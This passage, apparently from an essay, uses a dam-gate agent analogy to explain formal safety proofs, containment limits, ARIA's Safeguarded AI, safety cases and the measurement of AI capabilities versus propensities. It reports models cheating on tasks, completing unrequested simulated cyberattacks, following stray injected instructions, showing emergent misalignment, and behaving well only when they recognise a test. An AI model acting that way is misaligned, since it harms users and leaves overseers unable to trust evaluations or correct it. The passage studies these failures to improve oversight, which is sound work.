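However, an options proof is about the whole machine, including the lock, so it doesn't show that the program itself is friendly, just as the bolt didn't. A proof about the whole machine is often all people need. But the engineers could build this lock only because they already knew the right action in a storm, whereas Deep Blue's programmers didn't know the best move for every position.

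The proof also relies on Π being complete. If the agent can talk to the maintenance engineer and might persuade her to remove the lock, then persuading her is one of its options, and Π again contains policies that flood the town. The dam's owners must either cut the agent off from her or give a policy proof that it won't persuade her.

### Why no test works for every program

A policy proof requires someone to analyse the program. No automatic checker can read the text of any gate program and always answer correctly whether it ever floods the town. This follows from Rice's theorem, on which Jilk's result rests. The theorem rules out such a checker for every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

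For any program P, one can write a gate program that keeps the gate on slow release while it runs P, and releases fully if P ever stops. This program floods the town if and only if P stops, so the checker would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction, with an unspecified procedure that harms people in place of the full release. The construction works for almost any friendliness condition, since one can replace the full release with whatever breaks the condition.

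*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that makes the checker wrong by running it on the program's own text and doing the opposite of what it predicts. At the dam, the program releases water fully if the answer is "safe" and slowly if the answer is "unsafe". This resembles the chicken rule, except that the program contradicts an outside checker instead of its own axioms.

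Neither argument applies to a checker that may also answer "don't know". The engineers can refuse to install any program that the checker can't prove safe. They will reject some safe programs, but they will never install the contrary program.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people, is impossible in principle. Rice's theorem alone doesn't imply this, because it is about all programs and a superintelligence is one program. They therefore also assume that the superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input may contain any data such a program could run on, and that its language includes an instruction that harms people. They reject using only programs simple enough to verify, arguing that a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate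 change has to take in the state of the world and can't work within such limits.

But their assumption is about what the machine *can* do, while containment depends on what it does. A gate program could take any program people send, run it in a sealed part of its memory, and release water slowly whatever the result. It can simulate every program and its language includes "release fully", but one line is enough to prove that it never floods the town. It is also easy to prove that a gate program that obeys every program it receives is unsafe, because someone can send it an order to release fully. However, no algorithm can sort all the incoming programs into harmless and harmful ones.

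The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made a similar objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER concedes that such an AI may still be too complex to predict in practice, which is the more serious worry.

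Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate that worry with *busy beavers*, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They reported that, for about 40 programs with only five internal states, every attempt to prove that they run forever had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Proofs about particular programs are therefore possible even where a general test isn't. But this one came 35 years after the record-holding program was discovered, and it covers only programs whose instructions fit in a table with ten cells.

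### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues prefer building programs that are easy to check to checking arbitrary ones. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops. If the input has *L* bits, all 2ᴸ inputs can in principle be tested. The gate's weather report needs one bit, so two runs are enough. With 100 bits, the test would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs a second. They therefore suggest filtering the output instead, as the lock does at the dam.

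Loops can undo the guarantee, because an agent may keep running a language model indefinitely even if the model always stops after each piece of text. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The choice of final state matters, because a gate that stops permanently while shut will flood the town in the next storm.

They also suggest giving the agent a utility with a growing cost for time:

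U(*t*, *s*) = R(*s*) − C(*t*)

R(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, and C(*t*) eventually exceeds any possible reward, so stopping becomes the better choice. This guarantees that the agent will stop, but only if it maximises U, which is itself the kind of claim that needs a proof.

A general check can be impossible even if each calculation stops. Suppose that on day *n* the gate program runs P for *n* steps, then releases fully if P has stopped and slowly if it hasn't. The program finishes its work every day, but it eventually floods the town if and only if P stops, so no general checker can work for all programs of this kind. A limit on the program's whole lifetime, such as the counter, makes an exhaustive check possible in principle. Melo and colleagues stress that a checkable program may still fail the check.

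Real computers have finite memory, so for one machine of known size, an algorithm can decide whether a program meets the condition. The obstacle is time, because a memory of *M* bits has 2ᴹ possible states, far too many to examine even for a megabit. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that no general test exists even for finite hardware. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite structures. His claim concerns all finite machines together, so it does not rule out an algorithm for one machine of known size.

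### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about an agent that acts in the world must cover more than its program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. The *world model* corresponds to the gate's table, and the *safety specification* corresponds to the friendliness condition, though the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation about risk. The *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

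Their definition allows guarantees that fall short of certainty. The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification. If neither is available, it can be an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable with more computation.

Suppose the specification for the gate is a flood risk of at most 1 per cent a year. The agent holds in normal weather and releases slowly when a sensor reports a storm. In the world model, a storm comes on one day in ten and the sensor misses one storm in a thousand. The daily risk is one in 10,000 and the yearly risk about 3.6 per cent, so the agent fails. If the engineers add a second sensor that fails independently, and the gate opens when either reports a storm, both sensors miss one storm in a million. The yearly risk falls to about 0.004 per cent, and the agent passes. But if both sensors share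 a power supply that fails in one storm in 2,000, the true risk is at least 1.8 per cent. The verifier's arithmetic was correct, but the world model's assumption that the sensors fail independently was false.

A verifier also has to check more than one day. Suppose the reservoir's level is measured in whole metres, and the town floods when the level rises above 8 metres. In normal weather, holding adds a metre a day and a slow release removes one. In a storm, a slow release keeps the level steady. An agent that holds in normal weather and releases slowly in storms passed the one-day test, but it floods the town on the ninth normal day if the reservoir starts empty. The lock doesn't prevent this because it allows holding in normal weather.

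The engineers can change the lock so that it also forces a slow release at 8 metres. They then prove that if the level is at most 8 metres today, it will be at most 8 metres tomorrow:

1. In a storm, the level stays the same.
2. In normal weather at 8 metres, the lock forces a slow release and the level falls to 7.
3. In normal weather below 8 metres, the level rises by at most one metre, so it can't exceed 8.

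If the reservoir starts at or below 8 metres, these three cases cover any number of days. A statement that stays true from one step to the next is called an *invariant*. Invariants are often hard to find but easy to check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, relies on this difference for much larger systems. An AI would search for the certificate, and a small, trusted program would check it, as in chip verification.

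### Modelling the physical world

An intelligent agent may find and use features of the world that a simplified model leaves out. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) cites a search program tasked with designing an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

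The gate agent could do something similar. Suppose it gets more reward for opening and closing the gate quickly, and this makes the water slosh until it spills over the dam while the average level is still 6 metres. The town floods even though the invariant holds, because the model contains only the average level.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the danger. The engineers might assume that the water can reach 2 metres above the average and set the lock to act at 6 metres instead of 8. This protects against a rise of up to 2 metres from any cause, including causes nobody has imagined. However, someone has to justify the 2-metre figure, and an agent that benefits from sloshing may find a way to exceed it. A very cautious model may also rule out every useful agent.

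Ammann's plan adds a check while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicts, and a simpler backup controller can take over from the main one. Engineers certify the behaviour of all three together. At the dam, the monitor would detect the waves and the backup would release water slowly. This defence is sensible if the problem shows early and the backup still has a safe action, but it can't help once a gate has jammed.

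The specification can also be wrong. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This limit has the same baseline problem as the formula for harm.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, is part of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", which would play a role similar to the lock's.

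In late 2025 the programme cancelled the phase that would have trained specialised AI systems for this work. David Dalrymple, its director at the time, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably not have selected any team. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million for that phase to tools for modelling and proof.

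The revised plan, dated May 2026, also states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

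This is a reasonable retreat from the original goal. A program's text describes its behaviour much more exactly than a table describes a physical system such as a river, so a proof about software relies on fewer guesses. An earlier programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, showed that the approach can work. Its verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries people. Such a proof can establish that an AI can't get out through a flaw in its container, but not that the AI's permitted actions are good.

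### A predictor without goals

If a system made no choices, there would be none to prove anything about. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI". It would form theories to explain its observations, weigh them by the evidence, and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. A simple rule would then block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues count Bengio's work among the central examples of guaranteed safe AI.

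Suppose the guardrail at the dam blocks any action whose estimated chance of flooding the town is above 0.1 per cent. In a storm, it blocks holding the water back, because that is almost certain to flood the town. Suppose also that the predictor gives 90 per cent weight to a theory in which a slow release is perfectly safe, and 10 per cent to one in which it floods the town 2 per cent of the time. Its estimate is 0.2 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the slow release too. If the gate stays shut when the guardrail blocks every order, the town floods. The rule should instead compare the available actions, including doing nothing, and pick the least dangerous. But then the predictor, the rule and the motor together form an agent with a policy, and someone has to prove that this policy is safe.

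That proof might still be easier than one about an ordinary agent, because the rule is short and the predictor needs little more than accuracy. It does need something more, because a forecast can affect what it predicts. Suppose the dam's human operator will panic and open the gate fully if he reads a forecast that he will, and will otherwise stay calm. Either forecast would then come true if he read it. A predictor trained by rewarding correct forecasts might learn to give whichever one makes its later forecasts easier. Bengio's design is meant to avoid this by training the predictor to match the probabilities its data support, without rewarding it for what happens after it answers.

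### Trusting a successor

All of these proofs are about a program that stays the same. Suppose instead that the gate agent may write its own replacement, but may install one only if it can prove in a formal system S that the replacement never floods the town. If the replacement is "release slowly, whatever the report", this takes a few lines. It is harder if the replacement is cleverer than the agent, which then can't predict what it will do. The agent may know only that the replacement takes an action after proving, also in S, that the action is safe. To approve it, the agent needs to prove the following for every action *a*:

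If S proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

By Löb's theorem, S proves a sentence of this form only if it also proves that *a* is safe. To prove the sentence for the full release, S would therefore have to prove that flooding the town is safe. If S is sound, it doesn't prove this, so the agent can't approve the replacement in this way, even though both rely on the same axioms.

The paper on tiling agents that Yudkowsky announced in 2013 analyses this obstacle. One partial remedy is to give each agent a stronger system than its successor's. Let S₁ be S plus the assumption that S is sound, let S₂ be S₁ plus the assumption that S₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀ can trust a successor that uses S₉. After ten replacements, however, the agent uses S itself, and the series has no weaker system for its successor. Starting at a higher number only postpones this, and each generation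 can prove less than the one before, even though the program is meant to improve itself. Soares and Fallenstein list the general problem as an open research topic. They call it *Vingean reflection*, the study of how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than the reasoner.

An options proof avoids the obstacle. If the lock stays in place, every successor has only the two safe policies, so nobody has to trust its reasoning. Gumbau Mezquita claims that proofs that a safety property survives self-modification also have limits, but here the property survives because the agent can't modify the part that secures it. However, no successor can improve on the lock either. In the exceptional storm that floods one street after a slow release, even a successor that discovered a better response would have to release slowly.

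### Safety cases

Developers have no proof of either kind for the behaviour of today's largest AI models. They can instead write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development includes training, so part of the argument may have to come before the model is finished.

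A safety case can combine proofs with tests and expert judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues want such cases to give quantitative guarantees, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. Their example of a guarantee from testing alone is too generous. They say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, on the same kinds of road and in the same traffic.

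Some safety cases rest on the claim that a system is unable to do harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. This kind of argument is an informal counterpart of an options proof, because if a model can't carry out an attack, nobody has to show that it would choose not to. However, the evidence is usually that testers tried to get the model to do harm and failed, and another user might find a method they missed.

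At the dam, a safety case for a flood risk of at most 1 per cent a year might begin with the proof about the lock, but its other premises need different evidence. Suppose tests show that faulty sensors add a risk of at most 0.3 per cent a year, security experts estimate at most 0.5 per cent from tampering, and hydrologists estimate at most 0.4 per cent from errors in the river model. These limits add up to 1.2 per cent, so the safety case fails even though the proof is correct. The engineers would gain more from making the lock harder to tamper with than from proving more about its logic.

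## Testing what trained models can do and what they do

When the controller is a trained neural network, a safety case depends mostly on test results. Suppose the engineers replace the gate program with a language model that reads a weather report in plain English and writes an order to the motor. Nobody can read its billions of parameters like a short program, so the engineers can only run the model on many reports and count the orders it gives. If it orders the motor to hold in a storm, they can't tell from the count alone whether it was unable to find the right order or could have found it but did something else.

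### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They take the idea from a long philosophical tradition that analyses ability with a conditional. The word "reliably" excludes Kenny's darts player, who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. They put "tried" in scare quotes because they don't claim that a language model has a will.

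They developed this analysis because they think a simpler one, which they attribute to most machine-learning researchers, is wrong. On the simpler view, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and how the software samples the model's output. But suppose the prompt contains an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, followed by the question 23 + 34. The model's answer would be correct, but it would not be evidence that the model can add.

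The same thing happens in real tests. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. It did worse on examples built to defeat these shortcuts. GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset that researchers were using to test its causal reasoning.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across the test questions:

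If the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the model succeeds at the task.

They also give a test for whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that was told to output 57 fails the first half of the test. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also output 57, but it fails the second half because rewording the question is likely to change its answer.

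To measure a capability, researchers run the model on many questions under several sets of background conditions. They discard the outputs that fail the test for trying and calculate the success rate on the rest. Suppose the gate model answers 1,000 weather reports, passes the test for trying on 800, and gives the right order on 760 of those. Its success rate is then 95 per cent. To compare two models, Harding and Sharadin would give each its own best prompt, because a shared prompt may handicap one of them. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) take up this approach and ask evaluators to state exactly which version they tested, with which settings, tools and computing budget.

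The test for trying is cruder than the definition of trying. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 changes the question but not the answer, so a model that adds perfectly gives the same output and seems to fail the first half of the test. A gate model that releases water slowly in all weather also seems to fail, because it gives the same order when the report changes from normal to stormy. If a change counted as relevant only when it changed the right answer, there would be no relevant change to make to the weather report, because a slow release is best in both kinds of weather. The test then couldn't distinguish a model that protects the town from one that writes the same words whatever it reads. Harding and Sharadin accept that the test doesn't suit every capability, and suggest that researchers may have to examine the computation inside the model.

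### A model that never tries

Companies often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often a model tries to do something and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. After such training, a model produces hate speech in far fewer situations, but a little further training can undo the effect, as can a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around the model's training. Prompts can also affect trying and succeeding separately. Worked examples in the prompt help get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

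Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and it would then count as able under the analysis, even though it seems to have lost the ability. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised this objection in the 1960s. In Lehrer's example, a man has such an aversion to red sweets that he is unable to try to take one. He would get one if he tried, but it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Requiring the agent to be *able* to try doesn't help much, because the analysis was supposed to explain ability.

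Harding and Sharadin point to a possible amendment: an agent can do a thing if some other action is practically available to it and trying that action would typically result in the thing. This also covers a nervous dancer who flails whenever she tries to dance but dances well when she just tries to follow the music. For a language model, they propose to measure how available an action is by the total probability of all the outputs that would count as that action. This is workable, but it makes the definition of what the model can do depend on what it is likely to do. Capability and propensity are then no longer fully separate, and the difference between "can't" and "won't" becomes a matter of degree.

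If the gate model never tries to release fully in 10,000 tests, its success rate among attempts is 0/0, the same undefined fraction that arose for an action an agent never takes. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any claim that rests on few attempts. An engineer writing an options proof should go further and assume that the model can release fully.

If a perfect filter on the model's output blocks every order for a full release, the model keeps its general ability to give that order, but the deployed system can't carry it out. Like the steel bolt, the filter works only while it is in place, and the deployed system regains the ability when someone removes it.

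### Incompetent or misaligned

The 2021 OpenAI paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced the code-writing model Codex, made the distinction between "can't" and "won't" part of its definition of misalignment. It called a system misaligned if it is capable of doing a task that people want it to do but "chooses" not to. A system that fails because it lacks the ability is incompetent, not misaligned. More exactly, a model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, provided that it could have output A and could distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

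Codex met this definition. It wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code, and the gap grew with model size. It was capable of writing better code, since it did so when the prompt had no bugs.

The definition helps engineers decide what to repair. A gate model that holds in a storm because it can't understand the report needs better reading, while one that understands the report and holds anyway needs a different kind of training. But the definition can't serve as a friendliness condition by itself. A model too weak to understand any report would never count as misaligned, no matter how often it flooded the town. If engineers then trained it to understand reports and it still held in storms, it would count as misaligned even though its behavior hadn't changed.

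### Modelling a propensity

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, makes a similar distinction. It lists a model's propensities separately from its capabilities as sources of systemic risk. It defines propensities as tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as using capabilities harmfully, seeking power or colluding with other AI systems. It also counts a lack of reliable performance as a propensity, which the Codex paper would have called incompetence, so the two distinctions differ slightly.

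A propensity needs a different mathematical model from a capability. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance that a test-taker gets a question right rises with ability:

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* the difficulty of the question, and *a* how sharply the chance rises around *b*. More ability never hurts. But a person can be too cautious as well as too reckless, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out. They give each question a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and let θ stand for the strength of a tendency:

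P(success) = σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*′(*u* − θ)) / σ(*a*′*r*)²

The first factor is small if the tendency is too weak, and the second is small if the tendency is too strong. Here *r* is half the distance between the limits. Dividing by σ(*a*′*r*)² makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The slope *a*′ = *a* + exp(1/*r*) − 1 is steeper for narrower bands, which keeps the chance of success near one half at the limits.

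Let θ be the gate model's reluctance to release water, and suppose that in a storm the limits are −1 and 1, with *a* = 1. A model at 0 always succeeds. At 1 its chance of success is about 57 per cent, and at 2 it is about 7 per cent, because the model nearly always holds the water back. The chance is also about 7 per cent at −2, because the model opens the gate fully. If too much of a tendency does no harm, one can move the upper limit to infinity, which turns the formula back into the one for capability. For a tendency that should be as weak as possible, such as cruelty, one can instead move the lower limit to minus infinity.

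The width of the band depends on the situation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine an AI that prefers red things and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the preference would have to be much stronger.

Researchers tested four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being extraverted, and "ultracrepidarianism", or giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. The questions were easy, so that wrong answers would reflect the tendency and not a lack of skill. The researchers pushed models from six families in each direction and estimated the propensity, θ, as the value that made the observed successes and failures most likely. The estimates predicted behaviour on tasks that hadn't been used to make them, and combining propensities with capabilities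 predicted it better than using either alone. This is good evidence that the quantity is real. But θ changed with the prompt, so it describes a model under particular instructions and would have to be measured again under others.

In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released a larger set of tests in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, with 8,376 multiple-choice questions covering 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, altruism and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit an intended range of θ on a seven-level scale. GPT-5.1 then read the question and judged the range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions. Both ends were within one level for 83.2 per cent, though one level is a large margin on a seven-level scale. Every intended range extends to one end of the scale, so no single question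 was written to detect both too much and too little of a tendency. The check covers only the questions, and Romero and colleagues don't use it to estimate any model's propensities.

### Similar skill, different conduct

Two models can be about equally good at a job and behave very differently while doing it. The clearest evidence comes from the Task Alignment Benchmark, which Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) describe in *No More, No Less*. They started from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They removed something the agent needed to know from each task's instructions and put it where the agent would come across it, such as in a comment in a file. They put a distractor next to this cue, an irrelevant instruction such as one to create a marker file. A good agent uses the cue and ignores the distractor.

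*Cue utilisation* is how often the agent completes the task after seeing the cue. It counts only tasks that the same agent can complete with full instructions. This is the Codex paper's requirement that the model could have done what the user wanted. *Distraction resistance* is how often the agent ignores a distractor it has seen. The alignment score is the product of the two.

| Model | Terminal-Bench tasks solved | Cue utilisation | Distraction resistance | Alignment score |
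|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks of the ten models tested, but its alignment score was lower than that of Qwen, which solved fewer than half as many. GPT-5.5 typically finished the job but also carried out the irrelevant instruction, or distractor. Its score of 23 per cent combines how often it used the cue with how often it ignored the distractor. These rates come from different sets of runs, so the score isn't the share of runs in which it did both. Even if the rates came from the same runs, that share could be anywhere from 12 to 27 per cent. The distractors were also harmless, so the benchmark measures how often models follow stray instructions but doesn't show what they would do with a dangerous one.

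Mavali and colleagues also tried six defences against stray instructions. These tended to suppress the cues along with the distractors, so the agents misbehaved less but also got less done. Similarly, a gate model that ignored every message would be safe from a prankster's note but would also miss a storm warning.

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) studied a different skill, finding out what a user wants. A simulated user made a vague request, and the model could ask questions before ranking 15 possible tasks by how likely each was to be the intended one. With the vaguest requests, the 14 models put the right task first only 22 to 32 per cent of the time on average, depending on the kind of work. Dai and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the right task with its capability, meaning how well it performs fully specified tasks. Capability explained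 43 per cent of the differences between models on professional office work and 50 per cent on Terminal-Bench. A component independent of capability explained another 39 per cent on both.

This independent component isn't necessarily a propensity. When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of conversations in which a person had asked the questions, the median model's accuracy on a shopping task rose from about 25 to 49.5 per cent. The models could draw the right conclusion but were poor at asking good questions, which is itself a skill. However, each model committed itself at about the same point in the conversation whatever the kind of work, which does look like a propensity. GPT-5.4 did so after one or two turns and a small Qwen model after six to eight. 14 models are too few to estimate such percentages precisely.

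### When one number mixes the two

Cheating makes even a model's capabilities hard to measure. METR summarises a model's ability with its *time horizon*, the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

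Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which five succeed honestly, two fail and three pass the check by cheating. Its success rate is 50 per cent if the cheating runs count as failures, 71 per cent if they are left out, and 80 per cent if they count as successes. Harding and Sharadin's analysis supports leaving them out, because the output was directed at passing the check and not at doing the task. But if a model cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, leaving those runs out makes it look more capable than it is. Counting them as failures makes it look less capable than it is if it could have done the work honestly. Any way of scoring these runs therefore involves a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

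Rates of bad conduct have the same ambiguity. In September 2026, according to the news site The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute reported how often two OpenAI models completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. To complete an attack, a model has to attempt it and then succeed:

P(completes) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

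If both models tried in 30 per cent of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 97 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 21 per cent, and the whole difference between their completion rates would be due to skill. If both always succeeded when they tried, the whole difference would be due to propensity. The completion rates fit both explanations. A completion rate is how often a model tries multiplied by how often its attempts succeed. That combined rate is what matters to the people whose computers are at risk, but an engineer who wants to lower it has to know whether to work on propensity or skill. Astra also ran without OpenAI's usual filters against cyberattacks, so its rate describes the model and not the public product.

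Poor skill can also look like bad conduct. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Studies usually report a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, object that this rate depends on the few questions asked, the AI model that judges the answers, and the thresholds for a bad answer. They add that the rate can also rise because the training damaged the model's abilities. They measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, compare each model with the same model before the training, and record its capability. Across 8 models and 13 training datasets, they found models that had almost the same overall rate but behaved badly in quite different ways.

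How a test treats refusals also changes its result. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent responses, of which 60 are refusals and 8 are bad. The rate of bad responses is 8 per cent if refusals count as good behaviour and 20 per cent if they are left out. Domingues and colleagues count refusals as good behaviour when the question invites something dangerous, since refusing is then the right response, and exclude them when the question has a correct answer.

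### Questionnaires and recognisable tests

The simplest way to measure a propensity is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are weak evidence of how *agents* behave. Agents are language models connected to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. A questionnaire for the gate model might describe an approaching storm and offer three actions. The working controller would instead receive water levels, maintenance emails and forecasts, and would have to infer the storm from them. It might also act through dozens of small commands that each look harmless.

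Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion only if people who score high on it also act extraverted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young find little evidence of such a match in language models, and some evidence against it. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out when they work as agents. In one experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question still open. Their objection also applies to the battery of 28 propensities if anyone uses its multiple-choice questions to predict what an agent will do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested only predictions for other sets of questions.

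A more realistic test doesn't solve the problem if the model can tell that it is a test. Suppose the gate model recognises a share *w* of the simulated storms as tests and always releases slowly in those, while in the others it holds with probability *f*. The engineers measure a failure rate of

(1 − *w*)*f*

If *w* is 99 per cent and *f* is 50 per cent, the engineers measure a flood rate of 0.5 per cent. At the real dam nothing looks like a test, so the model floods the town in half of all storms. More tests of the same kind only make the engineers more certain of the wrong number. They would do better to make the tests harder to recognise or to examine the model's reasoning, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Domingues and colleagues report that attempts to train away emergent misalignment have produced models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when some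 feature of the context triggers the misalignment.

### Using a measured rate in a proof

Tests alone can't show that the model never floods the town or that it can't flood the town, because the model may still flood it after a report or a prompt that nobody tried.

Tests can support a weaker condition that limits the probability of a flood. If the gate model handles 3,000 simulated storms without a failure, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most one storm in 1,000. That rate is no better than the single sensor's, which was too high to meet the limit of 1 per cent a year. To show with the same confidence that the model meets the limit, the engineers would need about 11,000 storms without a failure. They could then use the result as a premise in a proof.

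This premise relies on several others. The simulated storms have to resemble the real ones, and the model mustn't treat them differently. The model, its prompt and its tools also have to stay the same, so even an update that improves the model's reading ends the guarantee. The options proof about the lock still holds after such an update because it doesn't depend on the model.

An average failure rate also doesn't protect against someone who chooses the inputs. Suppose the model goes wrong on one in 1,000 wordings of the storm report. A vandal who finds that wording can send it in every storm, which raises the failure rate to 100 per cent. A proof that allows for vandals needs a limit on the failure rate for each individual report, and random testing can't provide one.

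Copies of one model may also fail together, like the two sensors that shared a power supply. If the same model runs a main gate and its backup, and reads the same report for both, it is likely to make the same mistake at both. The engineers have to test the pair together or use controllers that differ enough that their failures are plausibly independent.

These difficulties matter less if a proof already covers the worst outcomes. The lock blocks full releases and forces a slow release in storms and at 8 metres, so the model decides only whether to hold or release slowly in normal weather below that level. If tests show that it wrongly holds on 5 per cent of those days, the town loses an average of 0.5 a day out of a possible 10. If that measurement were wrong, the town would lose some useful water, but the error couldn't cause a flood as long as the lock works and the river behaves as modelled.
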